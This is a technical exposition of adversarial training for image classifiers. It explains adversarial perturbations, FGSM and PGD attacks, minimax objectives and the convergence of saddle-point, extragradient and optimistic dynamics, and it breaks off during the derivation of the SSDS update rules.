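# Saddle-point dynamics for adversarially robust deep learning

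## Adversarial examples and training against the worst case

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resistant to small, deliberate changes in their inputs. Before each update of the network, an algorithm searches for the change to each training input that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered inputs. Saddle-point dynamics have the same purpose but avoid the full search. They adjust the network's parameters and the input changes together in small steps, in the hope that both settle at a good solution. Most of the experiments use image classifiers.

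### Perturbations and budgets

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record, and used a calculation on the network to choose each direction. The altered image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

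The altered picture is an adversarial example, and the change added to it is the perturbation, written u. Random changes of the same size rarely do any harm. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference with a linear model, which multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker moves every input number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The output then increases by εmn. For fixed ε and m, this increase grows with n, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has n = 3,072. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear over such short distances for the same argument to apply.

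The panda attack needs the network's gradients, so the attacker must have a copy of the network (a white-box attack). But perturbations computed on one network often fool another, so an attacker may not need a copy of the target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also lists attacks that only require querying a model, and physical attacks such as stickers on road signs and printed spectacle frames.

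Some limit on u is necessary, since an attacker who could change anything could replace the panda with a real gibbon. The usual limit uses the maximum norm, ‖u‖∞, which is the largest change to any single number in the image. Under a budget of ε, every colour value of every pixel may change by up to ε at the same time. Researchers usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues, 2019) used 0.03. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used 2/255.

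These numbers are disputed conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch attacks of that size almost every time. No classifier could withstand a budget above 0.5, because an attacker could then turn any picture into the same uniform grey. Robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack) therefore means little without the budget, norm and attack used.

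### The robust objective

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss on the data small. Nothing in that goal mentions an attacker. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, draw the natural conclusion that fragile networks should not surprise anyone: training optimised what it was set up to optimise. To get robustness one has to put the attacker into the objective:

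$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|u\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+u,\,y,\,w)\Big]$$

- w stands for the weights, meaning all the parameters of the network that training adjusts.
- (x, y) is an input with its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over the data distribution 𝒟. In practice this is the average over the training set.
- u is the perturbation and ε its budget. Every input gets a perturbation of its own.
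- L(x + u, y, w) is the loss, usually cross-entropy: a number that is large when the network with weights w gives the correct label y a low probability on the altered input x + u.

For fixed weights w, the inner maximisation finds the worst allowed perturbation u for each input, and the average of the resulting losses is the robust loss of w. The outer minimisation then searches for the weights with the lowest robust loss, the minimax solution. The order of minimisation and maximisation matters because the attacker chooses u after seeing w.

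Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this objective central to the field. They called it a saddle point problem because it nests a maximisation inside a minimisation, and they traced such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Strictly, a saddle point is a pair of weights and perturbations at which changing the weights alone cannot lower the loss and changing the perturbations alone cannot raise it, and a problem of this form need not have one.

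The objective is appealing because a robust loss close to zero guarantees that no perturbation within the budget fools the network on that data, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so researchers use an attack to find a bad perturbation and hope that it is close to the worst.

### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, on the panda. It takes one step:

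$$u = \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y,w)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each colour value increases. The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient and multiplies them by ε, so each colour value with a nonzero gradient changes by the full amount allowed.

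For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst one. For a deep network, it is a good one only to the extent that the gradient at x approximates how the loss changes across the whole allowed box. The approximation is often good enough for FGSM to cause many errors. With ε = 0.1, it raised the error rate of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to about 87%.

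Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. (The name comes from minimisation. Here the attacker climbs.) The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the following update K times, with step size α:

$$u \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\Big(u+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_u L(x+u,y,w)\big),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\Big)$$

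The projection is done by clipping, which moves any value outside the interval from −ε to ε to the nearer end. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of ε = 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. If the perturbation of one colour value starts at +3 with a positive gradient, it goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which is clipped to 8. It stays at 8 unless the gradient changes sign. Getting from the original image to the edge of the budget takes only four of the seven steps, so the attack can change direction on the way and still reach the edge.

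PGD handles a curved loss much better than FGSM does, but it is not guaranteed to find the maximum, because the loss as a function of u has many local peaks. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the robust loss, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. This happened often enough that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that scores every model against the same ensemble of attacks.

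### The training loop and its cost

Standard adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues ran it, puts PGD inside the ordinary training loop. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a minibatch of training images with their labels, typically 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on every image in the batch.
3. Feed the attacked images through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
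4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
5. Throw the perturbations away and draw the next minibatch.

Step 3 treats u as a constant, even though a different w would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, but neither condition holds exactly for deep networks. Because of step 5, the search for an image's perturbation starts from scratch when the image is used again an epoch (one pass through the training set) later, although the weights may have changed rather little.

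NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most reliable empirical defences. They train on the same objective, using ten attack steps and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training with PGD takes much more computation than ordinary training, though. The unit of computation here is a forward-backward pass, which goes forward through the network to get the loss and back to get a gradient. An ordinary weight update needs one pass. Each PGD step also needs one, to compute a new gradient with respect to the input. K attack steps and one weight update therefore take K + 1 passes, so seven-step training should take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

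Measured times are a little lower. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, or 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two-step training took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with the 3 expected from the count. The times are probably lower because an attack step can skip the part of the backward pass that computes gradients for the weights. Training time still rises almost in proportion to K, and a strong attack needs a large K. On ImageNet, according to Shafahi and colleagues, two earlier projects needed 53 and 128 data-centre GPUs.

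### Moving weights and perturbations together

The computation required by the inner loop is the first reason to update the weights and perturbations together. Esfandiari and colleagues proposed the stochastic saddle-point dynamical system (SSDS), which has no inner loop. Each training image keeps its perturbation from one epoch to the next. The weights take a step down the loss and the perturbations take a step up it from where they last stopped, so the attack builds up over the whole of training. This requires memory to store the perturbations, which for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 come to about 154 million numbers, roughly three times the 48 million weights of WideResNet-34-10, a network researchers often use in this work.

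Other methods also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, so that saving alone does not distinguish this approach. Shafahi and colleagues use a single backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, and train on each minibatch several times in a row. Wong and colleagues returned to FGSM, started it from a random point, and trained robust networks with each epoch taking as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

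The other motive for coupled dynamics is theoretical, and it is more distinctive. The standard loop is hard to analyse because each weight update assumes the inner problem has been solved, while the actual search stops after K steps at whatever point it has reached. Esfandiari and colleagues saw a significant lack of theoretically sound algorithms for robust learning. If weights and perturbations follow one joint rule, they form a single dynamical system, and one can study where it converges. SSDS has a convergence theorem, but it assumes a loss that is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbations, and Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks do not satisfy this.

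So a convergence proof exists for problems simpler than the ones people want to solve, and three questions stay open for the networks themselves:

- Does training settle at all, or do weights and perturbations keep chasing each other?
- If it settles, is the resting point the minimax solution, or only a place where both steps happen to vanish?
- Is the finished classifier robust to attacks that it did not train on?

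A theorem about the dynamics can help show whether and where training settles. It is much less informative about unfamiliar attacks, because even a perfect solution of the robust objective covers only the perturbations that the objective allows, on the data used for training. For example, Yan and colleagues trained a small residual network on maximum-norm attacks alone, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent for the weights. The network kept 45.81% accuracy under attacks of that kind, but only 8.05% under attacks with a limit on the sum of all the changes, which let an attacker alter a few pixels drastically and leave the rest alone.

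A network can also be vulnerable to perturbations within its training budget if the attack used in training was too weak. When Wong and colleagues trained a network on FGSM perturbations that always started from the unaltered image, its accuracy under a PGD attack with the same budget was 0.00%.

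## Saddle points and the dynamics that seek them

Long before adversarial training, economists and mathematicians studied systems in which one side adjusts x to decrease a function f(x, y) while the other adjusts y to increase it. In adversarial training, x stands for the weights, y for the perturbations of all the training images together, and f for the average loss. Most of the examples below use single numbers for x and y, because even these simple systems can converge, circle or diverge.

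### Saddle points, minimax solutions and stationary points

- A saddle point is a pair (x*, y*) with f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all allowed x and y. If the inequalities hold only for x near x* and y near y*, the saddle point is local.
- A minimax solution is a value of x that minimises max_y f(x, y), the largest f that the other side can reach once x is fixed.
- A stationary point is a pair at which the gradients ∇ₓf and ∇_y f are both zero.

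For the function f(x, y) = x² − y², minimized over x and maximized over y, the point (0, 0) is a stationary point, a saddle point and a minimax solution. It is stationary because both gradients vanish there. It is a saddle point because moving x alone raises f and moving y alone lowers it. It is a minimax solution because, for a given x, the maximum of f over y is x², which is smallest at x = 0.

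Now let x and y lie between 0 and 1, and take f = (x − y)², with x chosen to minimize f and y to maximize it. If x is chosen first, the best y is the endpoint farther from x. The best x is therefore 1/2, which gives f = 1/4. This is a minimax solution, but there is no saddle point, because when x and y differ, moving x to y lowers f, and when they are equal, moving y away raises it. Similarly, a network could have a most robust set of weights even if no pair of weights and perturbations is a saddle point.

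A stationary point can be neither a saddle point nor a minimax solution. Take f = y² − x², where x minimizes f, y maximizes it, and both lie between −1 and 1. Both gradients vanish at (0, 0), but any change in x lowers f and any change in y raises it, so both sides gain by moving. For a given x, the maximum of f over y is 1 − x², which makes x = 0 the worst choice of x. The saddle points are the four corners of the square, where the gradients are not zero but the edges stop both variables from going further. A saddle point therefore need not be stationary when the variables are limited, for example by a perturbation budget.

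### The minimax theorem

In the matching game, f ends up at 1/4 if x commits first and at 0 if y does, because x can then copy y. Going second never hurts. This is the max-min inequality:

$$\max_y\min_x f(x,y)\;\le\;\min_x\max_y f(x,y)$$

The reason is that, for any x′ and y′, the smallest value of f(x, y′) over x is at most f(x′, y′), which is at most the largest value of f(x′, y) over y. This therefore holds for the y′ that maximizes the smallest value and the x′ that minimizes the largest value.

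If a saddle point (x*, y*) exists, the two sides are equal and x* is a minimax solution. The maximum of f(x*, y) over y is f(x*, y*). For any other x, the maximum over y is at least f(x, y*), which is no smaller than f(x*, y*).

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which a saddle point must exist. John von Neumann proved the first version in 1928, for functions that are linear in each variable. A more general version requires x and y to range over closed, bounded, convex sets, and f to be continuous and convex-concave, meaning convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. The matching game does not meet these conditions because (x − y)² is convex in y, not concave.

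Convexity and concavity also make saddle points easier to recognise. If f is differentiable and convex-concave and its variables are unconstrained, every stationary point is a saddle point, because a convex function is lowest wherever its gradient is zero and a concave function is highest there. A method that drives the gradients in both variables to zero therefore finds a minimax solution.

### Descent in one variable, ascent in the other

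Saddle-point dynamics move both variables at once, each along its own gradient:

$$\dot x=-\nabla_x f(x,y),\qquad \dot y=\nabla_y f(x,y)$$

The dot means rate of change over time. A computer replaces the continuous flow with steps of size a. At each step, it computes both gradients at the current point, then subtracts a∇ₓf from x and adds a∇_y f to y.

Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa developed this method in the 1950s to solve constrained optimisation problems, and collected the results in *Studies in linear and non-linear programming* (1958). Suppose we want to minimise h(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0. Under suitable conditions, the solution and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 together form a saddle point of the Lagrangian h(x) + λg(x). Ascent in λ raises the multiplier while x violates the constraint, and a larger multiplier pushes x more strongly towards satisfying it.

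Arrow and Hurwicz (1957) gave the early history in *On Gradient Methods for Approaching Constrained Maxima*. Their 1951 theorem covered starting points near the saddle point. In 1955, Uzawa extended it to any starting point for functions that are strictly concave in the maximising variable.

Without such conditions, the dynamics can converge to a poor solution. If the matching game starts at x = 0.2 and y = 0.6, both variables increase at the same speed until y reaches its upper limit of 1, and x then approaches 1 too. Both gradients and f go to zero. But x = 1 is one of the two worst choices of x, because y could jump to 0 and raise f to 1.

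### Why the distance to a saddle point never grows

For convex-concave functions this cannot happen, and the proof takes only a few lines. Let (x*, y*) be a saddle point and let V be half the squared distance to it:

$$V=\tfrac12\|x-x^*\|^2+\tfrac12\|y-y^*\|^2$$

Differentiating V along the flow gives

$$\dot V=-(x-x^*)^\top\nabla_x f(x,y)+(y-y^*)^\top\nabla_y f(x,y)$$

A convex function lies on or above its tangents. Comparing f(x*, y) with the tangent at x bounds the first term:

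$$-(x-x^*)^\top\nabla_x f(x,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y)-f(x,y)$$

A concave function lies on or below its tangents, which bounds the second term:

$$(y-y^*)^\top\nabla_y f(x,y)\;\le\; f(x,y)-f(x,y^*)$$

When we add the two bounds, f(x, y) cancels:

$$\dot V\;\le\; f(x^*,y)-f(x,y^*)=\big[f(x^*,y)-f(x^*,y^*)\big]+\big[f(x^*,y^*)-f(x,y^*)\big]\;\le\;0$$

Each bracket is at most zero by the definition of a saddle point, so the distance to any saddle point never grows, wherever the flow starts. A function that never increases along the flow is often called a Lyapunov function.

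The proof uses the distance because f does not measure progress. Along the flow, f changes at the rate ‖∇_y f‖² − ‖∇ₓf‖², which can be positive or negative, so a falling loss may only mean that the descending side is currently moving faster.

The distance also served as a debugging tool. In an appendix to the paper by Arrow and Hurwicz, T. Marschak describes using the Johnniac, a RAND Corporation computer, to run the method on linear programmes. The variables had to stay non-negative. Setting negative values to zero after each step made the distance fluctuate when it should have fallen, so Marschak halved the step size near the boundary instead. This check requires knowing the solution in advance, which is possible for test problems but not for a neural network.

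### Circling without converging

The proof shows only that V cannot increase. V can still stay constant for ever, as it does for f = xy. This function is linear in each variable, so it is convex-concave, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). The dynamics are ẋ = −y and ẏ = x, so V changes at the rate −xy + yx = 0. The point (x, y) moves around a circle and returns to its start every 2π units of time.

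In discrete steps the outcome is worse. One step takes (x, y) to (x − ay, y + ax), and the new squared radius is

$$(x-ay)^2+(y+ax)^2=(1+a^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step moves along the tangent to the circle and so ends slightly outside it. With a = 0.1, the squared radius grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps the radius is about 1.64 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With a = 0.01, covering the same time takes 1,000 steps, over which the radius grows by about 5%.

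Limiting y does not solve the problem either. Suppose y must stay between −1 and 1, as a perturbation must stay within its budget. A continuous trajectory that starts far out slides along the limit and then settles into the circle of radius 1.

Arrow and Hurwicz mention that Paul Samuelson had applied the gradient process to purely linear problems and obtained oscillations of constant size. Korpelevich (1976), in *The Extragradient Method for Finding Saddle Points and Other Problems*, states the discrete version of this result. On a bilinear function (linear in each variable separately), the gradient method does not converge for any step length, except in degenerate cases.

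Adding (m/2)x² − (m/2)y² to xy stops the circling by making f curve upwards in x and downwards in y. V now falls at the rate 2mV, and the continuous flow spirals into the saddle point for every m > 0. A discrete step multiplies the squared radius by (1 − am)² + a². With a = 0.1 and m = 0.5 this is 0.9125, so each step multiplies the radius by 0.955, and after 100 steps it falls to about 1% of its original size.

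Convergence still depends on the step size a. The radius shrinks only if a is below 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.8 for m = 0.5 but only about 0.02 for m = 0.01. With that weaker curvature, the iterates spiral outwards at a step size of 0.1, even though the continuous flow converges.

### How much curvature convergence requires

Cherukuri, Gharesifard and Cortés (2015) proved in *Saddle-Point Dynamics* that the flow converges from any starting point if f is convex-concave and also strictly convex in x or strictly concave in y. A strictly convex function has no straight stretches. If there are many saddle points, each trajectory still converges to a single one, which may depend on where the trajectory started. The convergence theorem for SSDS likewise assumes strict concavity only in the perturbations.

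For f = xy − (m/2)y², which has curvature only in y, V changes at the rate −my². This rate is zero whenever y = 0, but if x is not also zero, then ẏ = x moves the point off that line and V starts falling again. V can therefore stay constant only at the saddle point. The general proof has the same structure. A bounded trajectory approaches a set on which V stays constant. If f is strictly convex in x, then x = x* everywhere on this set, so x does not move and ∇ₓf must be zero. The value f(x*, y) must also stay constant, and because it changes at the rate ‖∇_y f‖², ∇_y f must be zero too. Every point of the set is therefore a saddle point.

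With one-sided curvature, discrete steps follow a less regular path. For this function with m = 0.5 and a = 0.1, a step from y = 0 slightly increases the radius, but over many steps the radius shrinks by about 2% per step on average. Uzawa's *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter of the 1958 book, shows that for discrete steps under one-sided strict concavity, given any starting point and any neighbourhood of the solutions, a small enough step size brings the variables into that neighbourhood and keeps them there.

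A Lagrangian is linear in its multipliers, so any curvature must come from x. Cherukuri, Gharesifard and Cortés give the example of minimising (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² subject to x₁ = x₂. The objective is flat in the direction x₁ − x₂, so this difference and its multiplier oscillate just as x and y do for f = xy. Adding (x₁ − x₂)² to the Lagrangian damps the oscillation, and it leaves the solutions unchanged because the term is zero wherever the constraint holds. In their simulation, the flow went from x = (1, −2, 4) with a multiplier of 8 to x = (−1.5, −1.5, 3) with a multiplier of 0, which is a solution.

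Cherukuri, Mallada and colleagues (2016) weakened the condition further in *The role of convexity in saddle-point dynamics*. If f is convex-concave everywhere, strong convexity or strong concavity at a single saddle point is enough for the dynamics to converge from every starting point. Strong convexity at a point means the curvature there is positive in every direction, so x⁴ is not strongly convex at 0. The theorem also covers variables that a projection keeps non-negative, such as multipliers for inequality constraints.

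There is also a local test that does not need f to be convex-concave. It uses the Jacobian of the dynamics, the matrix of their derivatives at the saddle point:

$$J=\begin{bmatrix}-\nabla_{xx}f & -\nabla_{xy}f\\ \nabla_{yx}f & \nabla_{yy}f\end{bmatrix}$$

At a local saddle point, no eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. Imaginary eigenvalues correspond to rotation, and negative real parts to damping. For an isolated saddle point of a smooth function, the 2015 paper shows that the flow converges from nearby starting points if no eigenvalue lies on the imaginary axis. This test does not cover starting points far away. For f = xy the eigenvalues are ±i, and with the added curvature they are −m ± i. A discrete step multiplies the component for eigenvalue μ by 1 + aμ, which for μ = ±i has magnitude √(1 + a²), the same growth factor as before.

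### What remains when the flow does not converge, and the effect of noise

A convex-concave flow that fails to converge can only fail in one way. Holding and Lestas (2017), in *Stability and instability in saddle point dynamics*, showed that every trajectory approaches a motion that keeps a constant distance from every saddle point. (They assume that at least one exists.) However complicated f is, this limiting motion obeys a linear equation. With the saddle point at the origin and the signs arranged for x to minimise, the equation is

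$$\begin{bmatrix}\dot x\\ \dot y\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&-\nabla_{xy}f\\ \nabla_{yx}f&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x\\ y\end{bmatrix}$$

with the derivatives taken at the saddle point. Only the mixed second derivatives appear, the ones that couple x to y, and they produce pure rotation. The curvature of f in x and in y has to vanish along the whole of the motion, or it would pull the point inwards. To prove convergence, one therefore only has to rule out such motions.

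Oscillations of constant size leave the system vulnerable to noise. Holding and Lestas added random disturbances to the gradients and proved that, if the set of limiting motions contains an entire straight line, the variance grows without bound however weak the noise is. Quadratic functions whose flow can oscillate, including f = xy, meet this condition.

If f = xy and independent white noise of strength σ acts on each variable, the rotation does not change the radius, but the noise adds 2σ² to the average squared radius per unit of time, indefinitely. With the curvature terms included, the average squared radius R changes at the rate −2mR + 2σ² and levels off at σ²/m. This is relevant to training because minibatch gradients are noisy estimates of the gradients on the full data.

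Cherukuri, Mallada and colleagues proved a similar robustness to deterministic disturbances for Lagrangians with a strongly convex objective and linear equality constraints. A bounded disturbance leaves the system within a bounded distance of the saddle points, and the bound goes to zero with the size of the disturbance. So curvature is useful even when the flow would converge without it, because it determines how far noise can push the variables from the solution.

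### Extragradient and optimistic steps

Adding curvature changes the function, and unless the extra terms vanish at the solution, as in the constrained example, it can move the saddle point. Another remedy leaves f alone and changes the step. Ordinary descent-ascent spirals outwards on f = xy because each side reacts to where the other is now, and by the end of the step the other has moved. A better step would use the gradients at the place where it is going to end:

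$$x_{k+1}=x_k-a\nabla_x f(x_{k+1},y_{k+1}),\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+a\nabla_y f(x_{k+1},y_{k+1})$$

This is the proximal point method. On f = xy, each step divides the squared radius by 1 + a², whereas the ordinary step multiplies the squared radius by 1 + a². But the new point appears on both sides of the equations, so each step requires solving a system of equations, which usually takes too much computation.

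The extragradient method of Korpelevich estimates the end point with a trial step:

1. From the current point, take an ordinary descent-ascent step to a trial point.
2. Compute both gradients at the trial point.
3. Go back to the current point and take the real step with the gradients from the trial point.

On f = xy, the trial point is (x − ay, y + ax), and the real step leads to ((1 − a²)x − ay, (1 − a²)y + ax). The extra −a² in each coordinate pulls both variables towards the origin. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − a²)² + a² = 1 − a² + a⁴, which is below 1 for every step size a between 0 and 1.

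Korpelevich proved convergence for any convex-concave function that has a saddle point and whose gradients do not change too abruptly. Write z for the pair (x, y), z̄ₖ for the trial point and L for the Lipschitz constant of the gradients (they change by at most L times the distance moved). Then

$$\|z_{k+1}-z^*\|^2\;\le\;\|z_k-z^*\|^2-(1-a^2L^2)\,\|z_k-\bar z_k\|^2$$

The proof applies the same distance argument to discrete steps. If a is below 1/L, the distance strictly decreases until the trial step no longer moves the point, which happens only at a saddle point. The argument doesn't require strict convexity or strict concavity. The theorem also allows constraints on the variables, in which case both steps end with a projection back into the allowed set.

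The price is a second gradient computation per step. For a network, that means two forward-backward passes where a plain simultaneous step takes one.

The optimistic method avoids the second pass by reusing the previous gradient. Writing g for the gradient of f in x, it updates x by

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-2a\,g_k+a\,g_{k-1}$$

and y in the same way with the signs reversed. The step amounts to an ordinary one plus a correction for how much the gradient has just changed, on the assumption that it will change by a similar amount again. *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) traces this use of past gradients to Popov (1980), in *A modification of the Arrow–Hurwicz method for search of saddle points*. It requires memory for one old gradient but no extra computation of gradients.

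On f = xy with a = 0.1, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | New gradient computations per step | Squared radius multiplied by | Radius after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descent-ascent | 1 | 1 + a² | 1.64 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 1 − a² + a⁴ | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | about 1 − a² | 0.61 |
| Proximal point | a system of equations to solve | 1/(1 + a²) | 0.61 |

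The last three agree so closely because extragradient and optimistic steps both approximate the proximal point step. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019) showed in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* that the error in both approximations vanishes faster than a² as the steps get smaller. The ordinary step is a cruder approximation that lacks the a² term, which produces the inward pull.

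They also proved that both methods converge geometrically on bilinear functions with a square, invertible matrix and on functions that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. Bringing the squared distance below δ takes a number of steps proportional to κ log(1/δ). The condition number κ is large when f is much steeper in some directions than in others.

In an experiment with ten variables on each side and κ = 100, both methods converged on a bilinear problem where ordinary descent-ascent diverges. On a regularised linear regression problem, written as a saddle-point problem with curvature on both sides, ordinary descent-ascent also converged, but more slowly than the other two.

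Without strong curvature or a bilinear structure, convergence can be much slower. According to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), after T steps of extragradient, the last point has an error of order 1/√T, while the average of all the points so far has an error of order 1/T. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 100 times as many steps for the last point, but only ten times as many for the average. Averages can also converge while the variables keep cycling. Over one full turn of the flow for f = xy, for example, the average position is exactly the saddle point, although the flow never gets closer to it. Someone who keeps a network's final weights after training therefore needs the last point to converge.

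These guarantees for extragradient and optimistic steps all assume a convex-concave function. On other functions, cycles can have causes besides rotation around a saddle point, and looking one step ahead may not remove them.

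## Robust training as one system of weights, perturbations and multipliers

The multiplier method of Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa assumes that the constraints are known exactly. In robust optimisation, a constraint also contains an uncertain quantity, such as a measurement error, and a solution must satisfy the constraint for every value of that quantity within a given set. Adversarial training is a robust optimisation problem in which the perturbation is the uncertain quantity. Ebrahimi, Elia and Vaidya (2019) presented a method for the general problem in *A Continuous Time Dynamical System Approach for Solving Robust Optimization*, and later worked with Esfandiari on SSDS, which grew out of that method.

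### From known constraints to uncertain ones

Postek and Shtern (2021) describe two older ways to solve robust problems in *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation*. One replaces the search for the worst case with its dual problem, which adds variables and constraints and requires the search to be convex, or equivalent to something convex. The other keeps a list of bad cases. It finds the best decision for the list, looks for a case that breaks this decision, adds that case to the list and repeats. Either way, the problem can become too large to solve. A method that updates the decision and the uncertain quantity together needs neither the dual variables nor the list.

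For a known constraint g(x) ≤ 0 on the minimisation of f(x), the ordinary primal-dual dynamics are descent-ascent on the Lagrangian f(x) + λg(x):

$$\dot x=-\nabla f(x)-\lambda\nabla g(x),\qquad \dot\lambda=[\,g(x)\,]^+_\lambda$$

The bracket equals g(x), except that it is zero when λ = 0 and g(x) is negative, so that λ never falls below zero.

Now let the constraint be g(x, u) ≤ 0 for every u with h(u) ≤ 0. The robust dynamics have four equations:

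$$\dot x=-\nabla f(x)-\lambda\nabla_x g(x,u),\qquad \dot\lambda=[\,g(x,u)\,]^+_\lambda$$

$$\dot u=\nabla_u g(x,u)-v\nabla h(u),\qquad \dot v=[\,h(u)\,]^+_v$$

The uncertain quantity u is now a state of the system, with its own equation of motion. It moves towards values that violate the constraint on x, while the multiplier v pushes it back if it leaves its permitted set. According to Ebrahimi's talk abstract *Saddle Dynamics for Solving Robust Optimization and Adversarially Robust Learning Problems*, these dynamics also differ from the ordinary ones in that their vector field is not the gradient of the Lagrangian.

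The Lagrangian is f(x) + λg(x, u) − vh(u), and its gradient in u is λ∇_u g − v∇h. The equation for u leaves out the factor λ, which lets u move even when λ is zero. For example, if we minimise (x − 1)²/2 subject to x + u ≤ 1.1 for every u between −0.2 and 0.2, the solution is x = 0.9, because u could be 0.2. Suppose the system starts at x = 1 with u, λ and v all zero. The constraint holds with 0.1 to spare for the current u, so λ initially stays at zero. If u followed the gradient of the Lagrangian, it would not move either, and the system would stay at x = 1, even though u = 0.2 violates the constraint there. Without the factor λ, u rises at once. When it passes 0.1, the constraint breaks, λ starts to grow, and x moves down.

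The false resting point exists because λg(x, u) is not jointly concave in λ and u, even if g is concave in u. In the example, the product increases only if λ and u rise together. Postek and Shtern keep the gradient and change the variables instead. They replace u with ũ = λu, and the product becomes λg(x, ũ/λ), which is jointly concave in λ and ũ. Standard saddle-point methods then apply. After N steps, the error is of order 1/√N in general, and of order 1/N if the constraints are affine (linear plus a constant) in the decision and in the uncertain quantity. However, ũ has to stay in a set that scales with λ, so each step includes a projection onto the set of allowed pairs (λ, ũ). For simple sets, a formula or a bisection search is enough to compute the projection.

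### Deriving the Lagrangian for adversarial training

In adversarial training the uncertain quantity appears in the objective, whereas the robust dynamics expect it in a constraint. Write Lᵢ(w, uᵢ) for the loss on training example i with perturbation uᵢ. The problem is

$$\min_w\;\max_{h(u_1)\le0,\dots,h(u_N)\le0}\;\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(w,u_i)$$

Each uᵢ affects only its own term, so maximising the total is the same as attacking each example separately. The total is N times the average loss, so both have the same minimax solutions.

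**The bound t.** Introduce one extra number t and require it to be at least as large as the total loss under every allowed perturbation:

$$\min_{w,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N L_i(w,u_i)\le t\;\text{ for all allowed } u_1,\dots,u_N$$

For fixed weights, the smallest t that meets this requirement is the total worst-case loss, so minimising t over both the weights and t solves the original problem. This is called the epigraph form, after the region on and above a function's graph. It is a standard step in robust optimisation. Diehl uses it in the lecture slides *Robust Optimization* to assume, without loss of generality, that the objective contains no uncertainty.

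The constraint ΣLᵢ ≤ t is a single constraint for any number of examples, so it needs only one multiplier, λ ≥ 0, which adds the term λ(ΣLᵢ − t) to the objective.

**The multipliers v.** Each perturbation has a budget of its own, h(uᵢ) ≤ 0, and each budget gets a multiplier vᵢ ≥ 0. These terms have a minus sign, because the perturbations are on the maximising side and a violation has to lower the value they are trying to raise. The result is

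$$K=t+\lambda\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N L_i(w,u_i)-t\Big)-\sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,h(u_i)$$

The derivative of K with respect to t is 1 − λ. It must be zero at a solution, so λ = 1 for any network, loss or data.

### The four updates

SSDS turns the four equations of the robust dynamics into steps of size a. The weights and the bound t are both minimising variables and together take the place of x, so they share the first rule:

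$$w\leftarrow w-a\,\lambda\sum_i\nabla_w L_i(w,u_i),\qquad t\leftarrow t-a(1-\lambda)$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\;\lambda+a\Big(\sum_i L_i(w,u_i)-t\Big)\Big)$$

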